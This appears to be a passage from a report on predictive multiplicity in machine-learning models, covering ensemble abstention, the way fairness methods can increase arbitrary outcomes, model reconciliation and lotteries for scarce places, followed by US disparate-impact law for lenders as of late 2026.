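The usual way to combine models is bagging, which means training many models on bootstrap samples and taking a majority vote. Cooper, Lee and colleagues point out in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) that a bare majority can still be arbitrary. If 51 of 101 models vote to approve someone, training two more could reverse the result.

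They therefore measure self-consistency, which is the chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₁ of B models vote yes and B₀ vote no, it is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1)).

Among 101 models, a 51–50 split gives a self-consistency of about 0.50, and a 90–11 split gives 0.80. The developer sets a minimum, and the system abstains (makes no decision) when someone's self-consistency is below it. With a minimum of 0.75, at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree. In a second version, Cooper and colleagues first bag groups of models and then apply the minimum to the votes of the bagged models. These votes vary less, so fewer people are left without a decision.

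*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, describes predictions for some people as so variable that they are effectively arbitrary. Cooper and colleagues also found that on most common fairness benchmarks, models were close to fair once they had accounted for this variation, before they applied any method to reduce group differences. A developer should therefore average several models and measure the disparity again before applying such a method. The developer should also compare how often the system abstains for each group, because the disparity could be small among people who get decisions even if the system abstains much more often for one group.

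Abstaining has a drawback that accuracy figures do not measure. Meyer and colleagues observe that papers rarely explain what happens after an abstention, and that leaving a loan application undecided amounts to refusing it. A lender that abstains needs a reviewer, a deadline for the review, and a default outcome if the reviewer misses the deadline.

Averaging has other drawbacks. It often adds little accuracy, and if the lender reports only the winning decision, applicants can't see that the models disagreed. The lender should keep the vote count on file. A vote among 101 trees is also much harder to read than one tree, so a lender that chose its model for readability loses that benefit.

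### When a fairness intervention increases disagreement

Training a model to treat groups more equally can make its decisions about individuals less stable. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues trained random forests with different seeds to predict students' performance. The forests mostly agreed about each student. They then applied a standard fairness method to each forest, which reduced the group differences and slightly lowered accuracy. Afterwards, predictions were consistent for about half of the students but comparable to a coin flip for 20%, and neither the accuracy nor the fairness figures showed this inconsistency.

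Adding a fairness requirement can leave more equally good models to choose from, and so more disagreement. Long and colleagues give an example in which a model approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off, and the single most accurate cut-off is 0. Their fairness measure averages two gaps between the groups: the gap in approval rates among people with the good outcome, and the gap in approval rates among people without it. At a cut-off of 0, the measure is 0.15. If the developer requires at most 0.10, that cut-off is no longer allowed, and two others become equally good choices. People whose scores lie between those two are approved under the lower cut-off and refused under the higher one.

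Equal accuracy across groups does not limit disagreement either. Long and colleagues prove that m models, each with an error rate of ε and exactly equal accuracy in every group, can conflict about a share of people as large as

min(100%, mε).

As in the previous worst case, each model is wrong about different people, but now this happens within every group. The proof allows models of any form.

They propose averaging the scores of several corrected models, and prove that the chance that two such averages disagree falls exponentially as each includes more models. A developer who uses a fairness method should therefore measure the group difference and also retrain with several seeds to check how many individual decisions change.

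### Reconciling two models

Averaging combines predictions without asking which model is wrong. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein designed an algorithm called Reconcile that uses the disagreement to find and correct mistakes. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, describe and test it. It works on two models that predict probabilities:

1. Find the people for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. Separate those for whom the first model gives the higher probability from those for whom the second does.
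2. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of people who actually had the outcome.
3. Pick a group and a model whose average is clearly wrong, and shift that model's predictions for the group to correct the average.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than ε for less than a chosen share α of people.

Suppose one model predicts an average default rate of 30% for a group that makes up 10% of applicants, the other predicts 60%, and 35% actually default. The algorithm lowers the second model's predictions for this group by 25 points. This improves that model's Brier score by the group's share times the squared correction, or 0.10 × 0.25² = 0.00625. If the two models' averages for a group differ by more than ε, at least one must be more than ε/2 from the true rate, so there is always something to correct.

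Behzad and colleagues ran Reconcile 4,517 times on pairs of models from five data sources, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for thousands, and nearly always removed all disagreements larger than ε. Both models usually became more accurate.

To combine more than two models, they reconcile two, then reconcile the result with a third, and so on. This gave better Brier scores than a majority vote, but a vote gives only 0 or 1, and the Brier score heavily penalises a wrong 0 or 1. Simple averaging did better than Reconcile where they tried it, but Reconcile was more robust to bad models, since one accurate model was enough to keep the final result accurate.

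The order of the models also affects the result. On Adult, one order gave a final error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. An applicant could still ask why the lender used that order, so the lender should fix the order in advance or choose it by a stated rule.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* reduces disagreement among models, starting with the pairs that disagree most. It corrects the less accurate model in each pair by moving its predictions towards both the actual outcomes and the average prediction of all the models, and keeps the change only if it improves the Brier score on validation data. On four data sets with 25 models each, this reduced the rate of disagreements larger than five percentage points by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than with simple averaging.

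The paper adds two more corrections. Local patching adjusts a model's prediction for a person if its predictions for similar people in the validation data were consistently too high or too low. Used alone, it reduced accuracy by up to 4.2%, possibly because it used only five similar people for each adjustment. Outlier correction changes recorded outcomes that differ greatly from the models' average prediction.

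Outlier correction is hard to justify when outcomes are noisy. If 100 borrowers each have a 90% chance of repaying, about ten will default, and those defaults are not errors in the data. Relabelling them as repayments makes the models agree by removing the evidence that such borrowers sometimes default.

The 25 corrected models disagree much less with one another partly because the method pulls them towards a common average. The experiments do not measure whether the lender would reach the same decision if it repeated the whole process with new training samples and seeds, which would matter more to an applicant.

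### Too many qualified people for the places

In the examples so far, a lender could in principle approve everyone who qualifies. Hospitals and employers often have fewer places than qualified candidates, so even a perfect prediction would not determine whom to choose. Many different selections of people are then equally useful, which Jain and colleagues call allocation multiplicity.

In their small example, ten candidates compete for five places. Six are qualified, and a good model selects four of them and one unqualified person. The number of selections that do equally well is the number of ways to choose four of the six qualified people and one of the four others:

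C(6,4) × C(4,1) = 15 × 4 = 60.

Two good models might produce only two of these 60. With 25 places and 100 candidates, half of them qualified, about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible selections include 21 qualified people.

Jain and colleagues then simulated a hospital that offers extra care to some of its patients. They used partly synthetic data modelled on real hospital records and counted patients as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. The models used age, sex, past illnesses and past costs, but not race. For each combination of settings, they ran 250 simulations with 1,000 patients each. They searched for good models in four ways, kept those whose loss was within 0.01 of the best, and gave the extra care to the patients with the highest scores.

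The table shows results for 250 places when 32% of patients are qualified. The illness ratio is the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients divided by the average among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The table gives the lowest ratio found. Agreement is the chance that two selections treat a patient the same way.

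| Source of the selections | Different selections | Lowest illness ratio | Agreement | Qualified patients never chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point scores with different variables | 502 | 1.12 | 95% | 10.3% |
| Neural networks, bootstrap samples | 997 | 1.12 | 97% | 16.3% |
| Neural networks, different data order | 75 | 1.19 | 99% | 28.5% |
| Neural networks, perturbed weights | 54 | 1.18 | 99% | 26.5% |
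| All equally useful selections | – | 0.86 | 80% | none |

Jain and colleagues report a best ratio of about 1.2 from the good models, compared with about 0.9 in an ideal selection. Across their main settings, agreement was about 95% for the good models and about 75% for all equally useful selections. Between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place from any sampled model. They conclude that the Rashomon set delivers little of the fairness its supporters promise.

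The ideal selection has an unfair advantage in this comparison because it uses outcomes that nobody knows when the hospital has to decide. To calculate the ratio of 0.86, Jain and colleagues first picked the required number of patients who would turn out to be qualified, starting with the sickest, and then filled the remaining places with the sickest of the other patients.

The 80% agreement also depends on knowing in advance who would qualify. A random draw from all the equally useful selections gives places to about 219 of the 320 qualified patients, so each has a 68% chance, while each of the others has a chance of under 5%. For someone with a chance p, two draws agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). This is 57% for qualified patients and 91% for the others, which averages to 80% across all patients. The hospital could offer these odds only if it already knew who would qualify, and in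 that case it would give all 250 places to qualified patients. The theorem by Laufer and colleagues has the same weakness, because its fairest rules also require foresight.

The gap in the illness ratio also depends on how scarce the places are. With 500 places and the same 320 qualified patients, the ideal selection has a ratio of 1.21, close to the 1.25 to 1.31 from the good models. With only 100 places, the point scores reach 0.92, slightly lower than the ideal's 0.95. (The ideal puts the sickest patients first, so it does not have the lowest possible ratio.)

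Other parts of the study do not depend on foresight. A single model leaves out about 32% of the qualified patients. Using hundreds of networks that differ only in the order of their training data reduces this to 28.5%, while using point scores with different variables reduces it to 10.3%. If several hospitals want to avoid excluding the same patients, they need models that use different information, because using many similar models won't help much.

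Jain and colleagues also found that, among equally sick patients, all the good models gave Black patients lower scores than white patients. The hospital can't rely on choosing a different good model, averaging the models or reconciling them to fix a bias they all share. It would have to find better data or a better measure of need.

### Drawing lots

Jain and colleagues also tested a partial lottery. The hospital gives three quarters of its places to the patients with the highest scores. It fills the remaining places by lottery from the next-highest patients, with two candidates for each place and better odds for higher scores. If there are 250 places, about 125 patients enter the lottery for about 62 of them.

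In the setting shown in the table, 86.9% of the selected patients were qualified, compared with an average of 87.6% for the good models, a difference of about two qualified patients per 250 places. Agreement between selections was 94% and the lowest illness ratio was 1.11, both slightly better than in any of the four searches. Widening the lottery to half the places lowered agreement to 88%, but about ten fewer qualified patients were selected than with the good models.

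Jain and colleagues report that the lottery beat every search method on every fairness measure, but their figures do not fully support this. When 55% of patients were qualified and there were 250 places, the point scores had a lower illness ratio than the lottery (1.10 against 1.14) and less agreement (92% against 94%). The lottery still takes much less computation, since it needs only one model.

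Creel and Hellman favour randomisation because it stops many firms from excluding the same people. Jain and colleagues add that people with equal claims to a scarce good should have equal chances of getting it. Neither argument gives a lender much reason to refuse loans at random if it can fund everyone who meets its standard.

A hospital can reduce objections to a lottery by using it only as the last step. It can first average its models to remove disagreements that come only from training, and then ask a doctor to look for relevant facts that the models lack. If there are still more patients than places and nobody can find a good reason to put one patient ahead of another, a lottery gives them equal chances, whereas picking one good model arbitrarily does not.

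## What discrimination law asks of the choice

In the United States, a lender may have to defend its choice of model in court against two kinds of discrimination claim. A disparate-impact claim is that the model burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. A disparate-treatment claim is that the lender intentionally treated people differently because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Searching for a fairer model lowers the risk of a disparate-impact claim but may raise the risk of a disparate-treatment claim.

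### The three steps of a disparate-impact case

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) trace the disparate impact doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). An employer's education and test requirements had kept many Black workers out of its better jobs. The Supreme Court held that such requirements need a business justification, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

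Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. A case then has three steps:

1. **Disparity.** The plaintiff shows that the model causes the 20-point gap.
2. **Justification.** The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, for example because it predicts default well. If it can't, it loses.
3. **Alternative.** The plaintiff can still win by showing that another model would meet the same need with a smaller gap, for example one that predicts default equally well and approves 58% and 46%.

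The second step is worded differently in each field. In employment, the practice must be "job related" and consistent with "business necessity". In housing, the practice must be necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. At the third step, the plaintiff in an employment case must also show that the employer refuses to adopt the alternative.

Nobody has settled how accurate the alternative must be. Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", and others only "comparably" so. Black and colleagues cite a 2021 bulletin in which the federal regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac said it would be a violation to keep a variable that greatly reduced approvals of Black borrowers but improved predictions only marginally. On that view, a lender may have to accept a small loss of accuracy. Courts have also held that some extra administrative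 cost does not justify rejecting an alternative, although a high cost can.

### The argument for a duty to search

The plaintiff normally has to find the alternative, but rarely has the training data, the model or the money to do so. The developer has all of these and already compares many models for accuracy. Black and colleagues therefore argue that the developer should also compare the models' disparities. They want courts to require the firm to prove, as part of the second step, that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before using the model. They also want regulators to require such searches directly.

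No court had ruled on this proposal when it was made, but it has some precedent. Under federal guidelines from 1978, employers who validate a hiring test should make a reasonable effort to find alternatives with less adverse impact. Some appeals courts have also made employers show that no such alternative would work. A pizza company, for example, banned beards, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult. It lost in court because it could have allowed a medical exception.

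The argument relies on the claim that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always" exists when a model has a disparate impact. A model with very slightly less disparity probably exists in most cases, but a much fairer one may not. Laufer and colleagues reduced disparity modestly at best through simple retraining, while Gillis and colleagues deliberately searched for fairer models and removed most of the disparity on the FICO data. Black and colleagues accept that large reductions are not guaranteed, especially when the current model makes few errors. The evidence gives more support to a duty to search for a less discriminatory model than to a presumption that the firm would have found one.

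Adding a disparity measure to the usual tuning of a model costs very little, and so does testing different subsets of the existing variables. Collecting new data can be expensive, but it may pay for itself by improving accuracy. Some larger changes are also cheap. In a tax-audit example, predicting how much money an audit would recover, instead of whether someone had committed fraud, reduced the disparity without new data.

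A firm can always train one more model, so the proposed duty requires only a reasonable search, given the firm's resources, the available tools, industry practice and the size of the disparity. This standard is sensible but vague. The stopping rule by Hays and colleagues could make it more precise, though its certificate covers only the training procedure the firm chose.

The model that looks fairest on the development data may do so only by chance, so the firm has to check it on held-out data. Accuracy may also be the wrong measure for a lender that cares more about defaults or total credit risk. Stricter requirements leave fewer alternative models, and a firm could invent requirements to exclude fairer ones. Black and colleagues therefore want firms to justify both their performance measure and how large a difference in performance they will tolerate. They cite the independent monitor of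 Upstart, an online lender, who warned that if the tolerance is too narrow, testing becomes "window-dressing" because the firm will rarely adopt a fairer model.

A reasonable search also doesn't excuse using a bad model. If a tenant-screening model relies on eviction and criminal records that reflect discrimination, choosing the fairest version doesn't fix the main problem.

### The position in December 2026

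In an executive order of April 2025, the president told federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the main regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April and in force since 21 July, states that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing such claims in August.

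| Decision | Federal disparate-impact claims |
|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Available, because Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991 |
| Mortgages and home-equity loans | Available under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 |
| Car loans, credit cards and personal loans | Uncertain, because the CFPB rejects them and the Supreme Court has never decided the question |

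The strength of a federal claim therefore depends on the type of loan. The applications in the FICO data were for home-equity credit lines, which the Fair Housing Act covers. A federal claim against a lender that used the same model for credit cards would be much weaker.

The CFPB bases its rule on the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. Employment and housing law also contain phrases about effects, such as "otherwise adversely affect", and the Supreme Court has relied on them. Opponents point to a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, and to almost 50 years of regulation on that basis. They add that in 2015 the Supreme Court allowed claims based on effects under a part of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention them. The CFPB replies that closely related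 provisions of that Act do mention effects, while the credit law does not.

Courts don't have to accept the CFPB's interpretation. By the CFPB's own count, two federal appeals courts have found that the credit law allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the first two decisions on other grounds. A borrower who brings such a claim must now persuade the court to reject the CFPB's interpretation, as the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

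The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) has asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the rule, but not to suspend it while the case proceeds. NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued in federal court in Boston on 29 October. This was the second challenge to the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

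In January, the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Even if it repeals the rule, the Supreme Court's 2015 decision still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Private plaintiffs can bring those claims, and disparate-impact claims over employment, even if federal agencies won't.

State law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment, according to NFHA (2026).

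New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's claims that, under the rule, a plaintiff can rely on census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and the lender must prove that there was no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. No judge had ruled when the article appeared.

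If the association's description is right, New Jersey requires more proof than a reasonable search provides. A lender could offer that proof only for a class of models it can list or search completely.

### Can choosing the fairer model be intentional discrimination?

Suppose the lender picks one of two equally accurate models because it narrows the gap between white and Black applicants. A white applicant whom only the other model would have approved could claim to have lost the loan because of race. The dispute is over whether choosing a rule for its effect on racial groups is intentional discrimination, even if the rule itself never uses race.

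Black and colleagues argue that a lender doesn't discriminate by race when it chooses the fairest of several equally good models. The model applies the same rule to everybody, and the lender uses race only to compare models on past applicants. They also argue that nobody has a right to any particular one of these models, and that the lender doesn't give up a better one by choosing the fairest. They compare the choice to picking the site of a new school with racial integration in mind, which even some conservative justices have accepted.

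One of the two Supreme Court decisions central to the dispute is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost everyone due for promotion was white. The Court ruled that this was intentional discrimination against the successful candidates, some of whom had spent considerable time and money preparing. But it also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender that compares models before using any of them is more like that employer than like New Haven.

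In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected university admissions policies under which race decided some applicants' cases. Black and colleagues say that searching for a fairer model does not involve deciding individual cases by race. The ruling rested on the Constitution, whereas private lenders mainly have to follow the civil rights statutes.

The CFPB draws the opposite lesson from these cases. It argues that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to examine racial outcomes and change their policies because of them, which can amount to racial balancing. It quotes Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, where he described the employment version of the doctrine as placing "a racial thumb on the scales". The mortgage bankers make a similar argument against New Jersey's rule.

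The new federal rule also forbids neutral criteria that act as proxies for protected characteristics if a lender adopts them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A critic could apply that wording to a lender that adds a variable mainly because it raises approvals for one group. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' demographics and testing the effects of their policies. It declined, but didn't prohibit such tests.

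The argument by Black and colleagues seems stronger under existing Supreme Court decisions, at least for choosing among finished models before deployment. But no decision they cite concerns that choice, and the federal agency responsible for lending is now hostile to the reasoning behind it. The method also affects the risk:

- Comparing finished models uses group membership only for evaluation, so it is probably the safest method.
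- Training a model to reduce disparity often uses protected characteristics directly, and legal scholars disagree about when that is lawful.
- Different cut-offs for different racial groups make an individual's decision depend on race, and are the hardest to defend.

How a model narrows the gap may also matter. Suppose the original model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. One alternative approves 60% and 48%, and another approves 52% and 40%. Both reduce the gap from 20 points to 12, but the first does so by approving more Black applicants and the second by refusing more white applicants. If both meet the lender's needs, the first is easier to defend because it does not lower the white approval rate.

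### What a firm can record

A firm needs evidence that it chose the model for good reasons at the time. The records recommended for checking a fairness gain, such as the plan, the stopping threshold and every model tried, are a good start. For a legal dispute, the firm should also record:

- the business need the model serves, and why the chosen performance measure and tolerance suit it

- why it rejected any model with a smaller disparity, including the estimated cost of using it

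- who had access to data on protected characteristics, and whether they used those data for training or only for evaluation
- the date of the choice, to show that it came before deployment
- what the firm did about any problems that later monitoring revealed

The record should also explain why the firm expected the model's advantages to last, because Laufer and colleagues would judge the choice by projected performance.

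These records can also help a plaintiff. A note that the firm rejected a fairer model to save a trivial amount would support a disparate-impact claim, and one saying it wanted a particular racial mix would support a claim of intentional discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) says that under the new rule, lenders will face claims only where emails or other documents show intentional bias. A firm should therefore get legal advice, and settle the purpose and permitted uses of group data, before it starts the search. A justification written afterwards would be less convincing, and leaving out an inconvenient result could hurt the firm more than including it.
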